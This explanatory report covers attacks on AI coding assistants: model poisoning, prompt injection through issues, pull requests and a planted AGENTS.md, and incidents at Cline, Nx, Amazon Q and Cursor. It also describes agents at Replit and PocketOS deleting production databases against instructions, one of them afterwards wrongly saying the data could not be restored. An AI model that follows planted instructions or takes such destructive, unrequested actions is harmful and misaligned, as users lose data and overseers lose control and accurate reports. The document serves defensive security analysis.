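Developers with the completion tool accepted fewer poisoned suggestions, partly because they relied more on the web. Many pasted in examples they found there, which didn't prompt the tool to suggest anything. But one developer, who had already chosen a secure encryption mode, accepted the tool's insecure mode without question while fixing an unrelated error. The cybersecurity specialists did no better overall than the other developers. Some said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

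The database task shows how hard it is to attribute a flaw to poisoning. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a query vulnerable to injection, as many as in the group whose tool wrote poisoned code. The study also had no group with an unpoisoned tool, so the differences in the table could partly come from using any assistant at all. The study is now three years old, and its model was much weaker than current ones.

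In a more recent study, *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, used ChatGPT for two Python tasks, one to store and display website comments and one to encrypt and decrypt text. The attack assumes that a criminal has either hijacked the developer's ChatGPT account and changed its saved instructions, or got a malicious extension into her browser. The model itself was not poisoned. Seven of the eight participants with the hijacked account submitted code with both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 with the malicious extension.

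The extension left ChatGPT's answer on the screen unchanged and replaced the code when the participant copied it. Participants could notice the change only by rereading the code after pasting it. One participant submitted clean code, but he thought he had pasted something left over from an earlier participant. Participants who said they had considered that the output might be malicious missed fewer flaws, although with 21 people and several such comparisons, this may be chance.

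The study by Ryu and colleagues also had no group with an untampered assistant, so it can't show how many participants would have submitted insecure code anyway. It is still relevant to poisoning because insecure code looks the same to a developer whether it comes from a poisoned model or a hijacked account. Both studies suggest that developers mainly check whether code works, and that security training alone doesn't change this much.

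### Evidence of poisoning in real use

None of these studies documents developers using a coding model that an attacker had poisoned. Yan and colleagues made their own poisoned models. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, both with "backdoor" in their names. But these studies were not surveys of the models that developers use, so they don't rule out such poisoning.

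To prove that an attacker poisoned a model, an investigator would have to show that it has an unwanted behaviour and that somebody planted it. A phrase that doubles the rate of insecure code would be strong evidence, since it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Repeated use of one insecure pattern is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned it from carelessly written public code. The investigator would then need the training data, or a record of who altered the model.

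Reports of "malicious models" may refer to ordinary malware in a downloaded model file rather than to poisoning. Some model file formats can hold program code that runs when a developer loads the file. An attacker can use this to steal the developer's passwords even if the model itself is intact and writes secure code. Such malware is a serious danger, but it is not evidence of what the model has learned.

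Insecure output doesn't prove that a model has been poisoned. Ryu and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests for at least three of the 13 types of weakness they tested, including unsafe file uploads. Laboratory demonstrations can't establish whether any developer has installed a poisoned model.

Criminals already alter and host language models. Ryu and colleagues describe an underground market in models that write malware and phishing messages, and some sellers train their own versions without the usual restrictions. But the buyers want the malicious output, so they are not victims of poisoning.

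A thorough search that found no confirmed case would be only weak evidence that none exists. A developer who discovers an insecure line will probably fix it and assume that she or the assistant made a mistake, and she may not know that poisoning is possible. Oh and colleagues asked people who had taken part in a survey, most of them computer science students, about poisoning, and 91.9% of those who replied were unfamiliar with it. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data or weights, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner. CodeScan needs only the model's answers, but it is new and checks only for the weaknesses a tester names.

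There are also reasons to expect few such attacks. Ryu and colleagues argue that stolen accounts and malicious browser extensions suit criminals better because these let them change the planted flaw at any time. A poisoned model's behaviour is fixed once training ends, and the developer's data cleaning may remove the poison before then. This argument is more convincing for a criminal who wants quick access to one company than for an attacker who can wait and wants to reach many. Routine scans of sites such as Hugging Face, one use Bullwinkel and colleagues had in mind for their method, would at least show how common detectable backdoors are in open models.

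## When is an assistant's API call unauthorised?

A service that receives a request from a coding assistant usually can't verify that anyone wanted it made. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and planning projects, is a typical example. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department, covers assistants that connect to Azure DevOps through an MCP server on the developer's own machine. The developer asks for something in ordinary words, and the assistant picks a tool and sends a request to the MCP server. According to the guidance, the server then uses credentials cached on the machine to forward the request to Azure DevOps. Azure DevOps therefore receives a valid request from the developer's account, whether it was prompted by the developer, the model or text in a stranger's bug report.

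The service can check whose credentials came with the request (authentication) and whether those credentials allow the action (permission, which engineers usually call authorisation). It can't check whether the person responsible wanted this particular request (intent), because the request doesn't show this.

Giving an agent a token doesn't amount to approving any particular call, because the agent chooses its calls as it works. The difference between having a token and having approval matters less for an ordinary script. A script that updates a web address makes the same call every time, so whoever installed it has in effect approved that call.

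A developer can intend a call without asking for it explicitly. If she asks for a bug fix, she doesn't list the dozens of commands it will take, and an agent that ran only the commands she named would be useless. A better test is whether she would have agreed to the call if she had understood what it would do. People can usually judge this after a disaster, but it is hard for a program to judge before making the call.

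### The confused deputy

A version of this problem arose long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

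A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given request.

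Hardy could not blame any line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became dangerous when somebody gave the compiler wider rights. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two kinds of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing records could not name them as the output file.

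A coding agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position as the compiler. The attacker's text names the target, and the agent uses the developer's authority to reach it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, makes this comparison. It predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

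Capabilities would help less when a task requires access to both private data and a public page, because the agent would properly hold a capability for each. Hardy's story also doesn't cover cases where an agent misuses its authority without any attacker misleading it.

### Injected instructions

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the confused deputy problem with GitHub's MCP server, using repositories that the researchers had set up. They planted instructions in an issue on a test user's public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, included details of the user's private projects, salary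 and plan to move to South America.

The user's credentials permitted every step, since an account holder may read her own issues and private repositories and open a pull request on her own project. But she had asked the assistant only to look at the issues in one public repository. The harm came from the combination of steps, so a service that checks requests one at a time would have no reason to refuse any of them.

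Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub server, but also says, more accurately, that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have prevented this leak. It sells software that enforces such rules. Its claim that the limit preserves full functionality is doubtful, since some changes involve two repositories.

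In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, partly to stop injected instructions from leaking them. The protection is free on all plans. It blocks a common route for theft, but it would not have stopped the leak in Invariant's demonstration, because it scans for credentials and the demonstration leaked a salary.

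Manifold Security published a similar attack on Azure DevOps on 21 July 2026. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, the attacker places instructions in a pull request's description in a form that the browser doesn't display. When a developer's agent reads the description, it can leak data from other projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that the agent reaches this data with the developer's permissions. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the other projects if the developer has it.

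*Invisible Ink* says that Microsoft had built a guardrail but missed one route around it. About two weeks after Manifold published, Microsoft announced the full release of a version of the server that it hosts itself, in *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026). The announcement describes the server as offering "secure, contextual access" to projects but does not mention the flaw, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Microsoft had fixed it.

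### The agent's own error

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database, with no known attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and described the incident on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had allowed the agent to build and change his application, and Replit's platform gave it access to the live data. But he had also put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The deletion was therefore unauthorised. The database accepted it anyway, so the freeze evidently did not restrict the agent's access.

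Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying would prevent such deletions "categorically". The company also improved its recovery system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

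In a more recent case involving an API token, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the company that hosted the database, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

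Crane's company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

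Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. According to Crane, the agent's instructions also told it not to guess and not to run destructive commands in git, the program that manages a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. The git rule doesn't literally cover a request to a hosting company, though it was obviously meant to prevent destructive actions the user hadn't asked for. Crane had created the token so that a command-line tool could add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

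Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Railway's service accepted the request because the token was valid, as it would have for a script. He summarises the rule as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that Crane's covered the whole account. He concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging might well have blocked the deletion. But the narrower tokens he lists restrict where a program can act rather than what it can do there. He describes finer permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.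 Crane is therefore partly right, since Abdelwahab lists no token that can only change domains.

The loss was temporary, though Crane did not know this when he wrote. His company restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the delay to that route, which gives users time to notice a mistaken request even though the service cannot check intent. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing its token permissions.

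In Invariant's demonstration, the agent leaked private data using GitHub's predefined tools. Abdelwahab is therefore too optimistic when he argues that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's own MCP server because the server offers only predefined tools.

When questioned, both agents wrote that they had broken their instructions. Replit's wrote that it had panicked, and the one at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. These statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of an action without a reliable record of what caused it. Replit's agent also wrote that Lemkin could not restore his data, but he then restored it himself. The request that Railway received and the access that came with the token are firmer evidence.

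### Stolen credentials

An attacker who has the credentials can make the call without going through the victim's assistant. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework for automated hacking with AI agents, to search GitHub for application secrets, which applications use to prove their identity to a service. With the secrets they found, the attackers' agents took over the applications and acted inside the organisations that used them. These agents carried out much of the attack, but the victims need not have used a coding assistant themselves.

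Developers can also be tricked into giving access away. Some command-line tools show a short code when a user signs in, which she confirms by entering it on a web page. In device code phishing, the attacker starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code. She thinks she is approving a different sign-in, and the attacker's device receives the access. Oren and Edry (2026), in *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, showed in laboratory research that this can work against coding agents, using GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as an example. They note that the technique applies to any program that signs in this way, not only AI tools.

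One cause of unauthorised calls can lead to another. For example, an injected instruction helped an attacker steal a publishing token from the makers of Cline, which the attacker could then use directly.

### What the logs would show

An investigator who starts with the service's log may not learn that an agent was involved. In guidance it has since replaced, Defra points out that Azure DevOps records everything an agent does under the human user's identity, and that the standard logs don't easily separate the agent's changes from the user's. Defra calls this a "technical blind spot". The investigator needs records from elsewhere to tell the causes apart.

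| Cause | Service's log | Agent's session record | Origin of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Valid credentials, permitted request | Text from an outsider that asks for the action, followed by the call | Usually the developer's machine or pipeline |
| Agent's own error | Valid credentials, permitted request | The call, with no outside text that asks for it | Usually the developer's machine or pipeline |
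| Stolen credentials | Valid credentials, permitted request | No matching call | Often an unfamiliar address or program |

The session record is the most useful of these if it includes everything the agent read. A list of commands would show that an agent fetched a private file and opened a pull request, but it wouldn't show the issue containing the instructions to do so. The attacker may also have edited or deleted the issue by the time anyone looks.

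Even in a complete record, a harmful call by a poisoned model can look like an honest mistake, because the text that triggers it can be ordinary and not ask for anything. The origin of a request is not conclusive either. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the attacker gained a remote session on the developer's own machine, so any calls made from there would have come from the usual address.

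Defra recommends that security teams watch for unusual volumes of activity from individual accounts. This might reveal an agent copying hundreds of files, but it might miss a single request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### How approval shifts the line

An approval prompt lets the developer state her intent before a call goes out. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the GitHub leak by checking each agent action. Claude's desktop application asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" and then stop watching.

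Whether the leak is still unauthorised after that choice depends on what the user agreed to. She allowed the agent to open pull requests, but she didn't know that one would contain her salary. Judged by what she would have accepted if she had understood this, the call is unauthorised. But the vendor can point out that she changed the setting herself, and the record will include her approval of the tool.

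An approval prompt also has to give the developer enough information to decide. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume by a string of characters, from which Crane could not have known that it held live data. But the request also showed that the action was a deletion, which he had not asked for, so a prompt might have been enough. His account doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking.

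Broad tokens have a similar effect to approval in advance. The owner wants a program to do one thing but gives it a token that permits many others, often without realising it. This can be harmless for years if the program does only that one thing. Crane's token posed little danger of accidental deletion while only a domain tool used it, but that changed when an agent could read the file that held it and use it for something else. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in a similar way when its existing code gained new authority.

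With automatic approval, software such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode decides whether to allow a call, instead of the developer. An unrequested deletion should be relatively easy for it to catch. A harmful pull request is harder to catch, because opening one is a normal part of an agent's work and the harm may be in a few lines of its text. If the classifier allows such a call, no person has approved the call itself, only the use of the classifier.

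### Packages that nobody chose

Sometimes an agent contacts a source that no one selected. Coding models occasionally recommend software packages that have plausible names but don't exist. An attacker who finds out which names models tend to invent can register one on a public package registry and upload malicious code under it. This is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelt versions of popular names.

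In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that coding models invent by mistake, then waits for an agent to install it. The attack requires no injected text or stolen credentials. Public registries generally let anyone download a package without a token, so there is no permission check. The developer may have told the agent it could install whatever it needed, but she did not choose this publisher, and the model may have been inventing the name before the publisher registered it.

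Until an attacker registers the name, installation fails and the error reveals the model's mistake. After that, installation succeeds, and the attacker's code may run with the developer's access rights.

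## What happened in the documented attacks?

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts and machines. In December 2025, Fortune reported a few exploits and near-misses involving AI coding tools, but no wide-scale attack carried out by breaching such a tool. In five cases between July 2025 and October 2026, outsiders tampered with coding tools, planted instructions for them or used them to look for secrets. The attack on Cline is the best documented, because the company and the researcher who tried to warn it both published detailed accounts.

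### Cline: the timeline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line tool. In December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, to sort new issues on Cline's GitHub page. Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan found a way for a stranger to use an issue to obtain Cline's publishing tokens. The dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* and Khan's account, *Clinejection*.

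| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent to its pipeline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and then to the chief executive, and neither replies |
| 31 January – 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
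| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they have working publishing credentials for Cline, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses a token that Cline had not revoked to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
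| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later |

The weakness was therefore open for 50 days, and Cline had a private report of it for 39 of them.

### How an issue could lead to a release

The attack started with the text of an issue and went through the agent, a shared build cache and a publishing token. Cline had turned off the default rule that only people with write access can start Anthropic's action, and had allowed the agent to run shell commands. The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions there.

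Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5, the same model Cline used. The agent ran his commands in every attempt. Isbarov and colleagues found that capable models mostly refused instructions that arrived in this way, but Khan's result suggests that refusal depends on the wording. He had made his instruction look like a routine preparatory step.

An attacker who controlled the sorting job could read Cline's code and write to its issues, but could not change the code, and the only valuable secret the job held was a key for Anthropic's models. However, GitHub lets the automated jobs on a project's main branch share a cache of files so that they don't have to fetch the same packages every time. An attacker could use the sorting job to replace files in the cache and then wait for another job to load them. The job that published Cline's test version each night loaded files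 from this cache, and it held the publishing tokens.

Anyone with the tokens for the test version could also publish the real product. The two editor marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. That rule applied only to Cline's own release process, so someone with the npm token could bypass it by publishing to npm directly.

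Only the first step in this chain needed AI, in which a model read a stranger's sentence and ran a command because of it. The rest were established ways to attack a build system, and Khan had already released a tool that automates the attack on the cache. But the first step made the attack much easier to start. Khan points out that an attacker would previously have had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find another flaw in the pipeline. Cline itself described its set-up as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

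### The token that Cline missed

Cline reacted quickly once Khan's findings were public. It replaced its tokens for the two editor marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked a management page on npm's website, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

The anonymous email gave Cline a second chance to find the mistake. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit's finding was correct at the time, but one of the old tokens still worked. Cline admitted this to Khan on 17 February, after somebody had used the token.

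### What the unauthorised release installed

According to Cline, version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release in one file, which had a new version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent, during set-up. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the earlier one. Nobody altered the editor extensions.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries, flagged the release at 3:40 a.m. California time, 14 minutes after it appeared. The release stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of people affected is probably smaller because automated build systems also download packages and may download the same one repeatedly.

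Security companies disagree about how dangerous the release was. StepSecurity describes OpenClaw as a persistent backdoor, a program that gives someone lasting access to a machine. It says OpenClaw installs itself as a background service that survives a restart, and that it could have exposed cloud credentials on build machines. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considers the overall impact low because the installation did not set up or start that service.

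Cline's comparison of the two versions supports Plate, since the added instruction only installed the package. OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also rates the incident low severity. Users received a program they had not asked for, but nothing in the release started it.

The impact was low only because of what the attacker chose to publish. The same token would have let them publish an altered version of Cline that stole its users' credentials. Cline checked every release it had published since 21 December, on all four of its distribution channels, and found no other unauthorised version. It has since stopped using AI to sort issues and no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens.

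### What remains unknown about the Cline attacker

Nobody has publicly identified the person who published version 2.3.0 or established what they wanted. Installing harmless software might have been a prank, a warning to Cline or a test of whether the token worked.

It isn't certain that the attacker used the issue-sorting agent either. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline explains what an attacker could have done through the agent, but does not say that this attacker did so.

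Khan presumes that the person who published the release exploited the weakness he had found, and the circumstantial evidence for this is fairly strong. In the release jobs that failed from 31 January to 3 February, Khan found an unusual fault that his own cache tool can leave behind. The agent was still running then, and he calls it the most obvious way in, though he could not confirm this. A week after those failures, the anonymous emailer claimed to have credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the editor marketplaces. The npm credential turned out to be active.

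The failures also began before Khan published anything, so whoever caused them did not learn of the weakness from his article. He notes that another company, Aikido Security, had already publicly described this type of mistake. Prompt injection was therefore probably the first step in the theft, but nobody has proved it. More than one person could also have been behind the suspicious jobs, the email and the release.

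### Amazon Q: a request to delete everything

Seven months before the Cline release, an attacker put much more dangerous code into the Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor VS Code. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too broad a scope. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

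The added code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent and ask it for commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources (JFrog, *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code*, 2025). AWS found that the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, and therefore concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems.

Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the attacker's change to 13 July 2025 and the release to 17 July. AWS discovered the problem on 23 July, six days after the release, after security researchers pointed it out. A working version of the data-wiping commands could have done a great deal of damage in that time. AWS's bulletin doesn't give the number of installations.

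AWS revoked and replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0, because existing installations still contained the faulty code.

CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed the goal was to expose "AI security theater". There is no independent evidence for this motive. The claim would fit a payload that was never meant to work, but a simple mistake would produce the same error.

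Code in an extension can delete files directly, so the attacker didn't need an AI agent for that. But an agent can work out for itself what there is to delete, much as the agent in Liu and colleagues' tests worked out where to look for credentials.

### Nx: malware that asked AI tools for help

A month later, attackers used the same idea in working code when they compromised npm packages for Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects. Nx had about 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). Many developers who use Nx also have a coding assistant installed.

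On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. They had stolen the project's publishing token through an injection flaw in its GitHub pipeline, according to the project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). The pipeline ran an outsider's text as part of a command, which is an older kind of injection that doesn't involve an AI model reading the text.

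The attack route was otherwise very similar to the one Khan later found at Cline. In each case, an outsider could send text to a pipeline, gain control of a job and obtain a token for publishing to npm. Attackers could therefore do this before pipelines included agents. Cline's agent reintroduced the weakness in a form that was harder to recognise, because the harmful text looked like a sentence rather than code.

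The malicious packages ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), the code scanned the developer's files, collected credentials and posted them in a new repository under her GitHub account. The repositories were public, so anyone who found them could read the contents.

The script also checked whether the machine had command-line agents from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with the usual permission checks turned off and asked it to look for sensitive files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* identifies at least three variants of the malware, all of which looked for these agents. The attackers changed the wording of their request between variants, possibly to get better results from the models.

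Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine. A coding agent suits this approach, but an ordinary program can also search a disk for credentials, so the AI tools were useful to the attackers but not essential. Gooding and colleagues call the incident one of the first documented supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim installs) to misuse such tools.

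The malicious packages were available for about four hours, but the effects lasted much longer. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the repositories of stolen data were exposed for about eight hours before GitHub disabled them on 27 August. That gave the attackers and others time to download them. From 28 August, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Okta estimates that thousands of developer credentials were stolen.

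The Nx team needed several attempts to stop the attack. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that the team revoked all its npm publishing tokens late on 26 August and published an advisory about two hours later. The team then found that its own editor extension had been automatically installing the malicious versions, and took another five hours to release a corrected extension. Nx now requires a person to approve every release.

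### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

The Nx attackers had to get malicious code onto a machine before they could use its AI tools. In a case published on 22 October 2026, a text file was enough to make an agent try to install malware. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing a malicious npm package, and none of the package's code ran. Forever Security recognised the package from a malware campaign that had gone largely unnoticed for about two years.

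The company traced the agent's action to a planted file in the customer's Downloads folder named AGENTS.md, the kind of instruction file that OpenAI's Codex uses. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and the instruction to install the package was in a section near the end. Another instruction was for the agent to change its own settings, which could have allowed the attack to continue in later sessions in other folders.

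To see whether the attack would have worked, Forever Security gave the same file to Codex in an isolated virtual machine. The company says the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), most of those attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package only once. They also wrote a different file for Claude Code, which made the agent leak a login token in about half of their tests. The problem is therefore not limited to Codex, but nobody has reported finding such a file outside the laboratory.

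Even a successful installation might have done little on this customer's machine. David describes the campaign as delivering malware to Windows, but the planted file relied on a macOS feature. The file's author may have reused an existing package without checking that it suited the target.

Forever Security thinks a website could have planted the file, because many browsers let a page save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Forever Security built a page that did this. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they showed a notification. Brave asked for permission first.

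But neither the customer nor Forever Security could establish how the real file arrived. The company caught the file and an agent following it. Delivery by a website has so far been shown only in a demonstration. The company's summary for managers blurs this distinction by warning that a website can quietly plant such a file and then saying that the attack "isn't theoretical" because the company caught one on a real machine.

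The attack only works if somebody starts an agent in the Downloads folder, so the summary's claim that nobody has to make a mistake is debatable. Forever Security says people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded, and that about half of its customers have an agent running there. David could not check that figure, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack.

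The attack is known to have reached only one machine. By 26 October, npm had replaced the malicious package with a placeholder. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. This is not an ordinary bug, but the companies could still make their agents ask the user before following instructions from a folder that websites can write to.

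### Cursor: a tampered copy of Claude Code

A week later, on 29 October 2026, Cursor found a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace its editor uses for extensions. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites a member of Anthropic's technical staff who said the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine.

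Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks after the attack, reports that it began at Fireworks, a company that provides infrastructure for running and training AI models. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding agent traces. Cursor trained models on these traces, which record what agents and their users did in past sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it and copied the data.

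A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to access some of the online tools that Cursor's staff work with, which contained more credentials, old source code and customer support emails. The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place the tampered extension directly on the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. Open VSX, the original source of the extensions, never held the malicious copy, so checking there would not have revealed the tampering.

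The exposed traces make this more serious than an ordinary theft of keys, because the record of a session may contain any password or key that the agent read. Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in them. Even so, the attacker needed only a few useful credentials to get much further into the company.

The extension collected details from an affected machine, such as the user's name, the operating system and the names of environment variables, and sent them to the attacker. It added the attacker's key to the keys the machine accepts for remote login. It then tried to switch on the remote login service and open a connection the attacker could use to get in.

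Cursor says that this last step failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights and its code contained errors. That failure may not have protected developers who had already turned on remote login. Cursor told everyone affected to remove the attacker's additions and replace their credentials, and warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

Cursor removed the malicious copies, closed the marketplace while checking and rebuilding it, and found no other altered extensions. It also worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt.

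It is not clear who tampered with the extension. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks suffered two break-ins in October. Investigators blamed the first on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which Greig does not name. Even if they were right, the key could have leaked in either break-in and passed to somebody else.

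### Which threats do the cases illustrate?

None of the five cases involved model poisoning, although some of the terms used to describe them suggest it. Khan writes of cache "poisoning" at Cline, which means replacing stored files and does not affect a model. The "backdoor" in the Claude Code extension was a way to log in to a machine, not a behaviour trained into Claude. The attacker in the Cursor case reached data intended for training, but the stolen key allowed only reading, so the attacker could not have used it to plant harmful examples there.

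The Downloads case is the clearest example of prompt injection, because Forever Security caught an agent acting on planted instructions. Cline is a probable example. Amazon Q and Nx are borderline. In both cases, malicious code gave agents, or was meant to give them, requests that their users had not made. But that code was already on the machine, and the requests would have reached the agent as if the user had typed them, so training a model to distrust web pages and issues would not have helped.

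Unauthorised API calls are much more common in these cases. The attackers used valid credentials to publish packages, change a repository or replace an extension, and the services accepted their requests. Most of these calls came from attackers or their malware rather than a coding assistant. The exception is the agent in the Downloads folder, which tried to fetch a package from a public registry. That request needed no credentials, so it only loosely fits the definition of an unauthorised call.

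Only the Nx attack is known to have caused large losses, and luck helped limit the damage in the other cases. Errors in the attackers' code stopped the Amazon Q attack and weakened the one on Cursor's users, and the Cline attacker chose to install something harmless. The limited damage in these cases is therefore weak evidence that the tools were well protected.

The table sorts the cases by the coding tool's role. The Cline attack also ended in a tampered release. The Nx attackers tampered with a distribution channel too, but they altered a build system rather than a coding assistant.

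| Case | Kind of attack | Prompt injection | Model poisoning | Unauthorised API call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Injection into an agent (probable), then a tampered release | Probably, through an issue | No | Yes: publishing with a stolen token |
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Injection into an agent | Yes, through an instruction file | No | Loosely: an attempt to fetch a malicious package, blocked |
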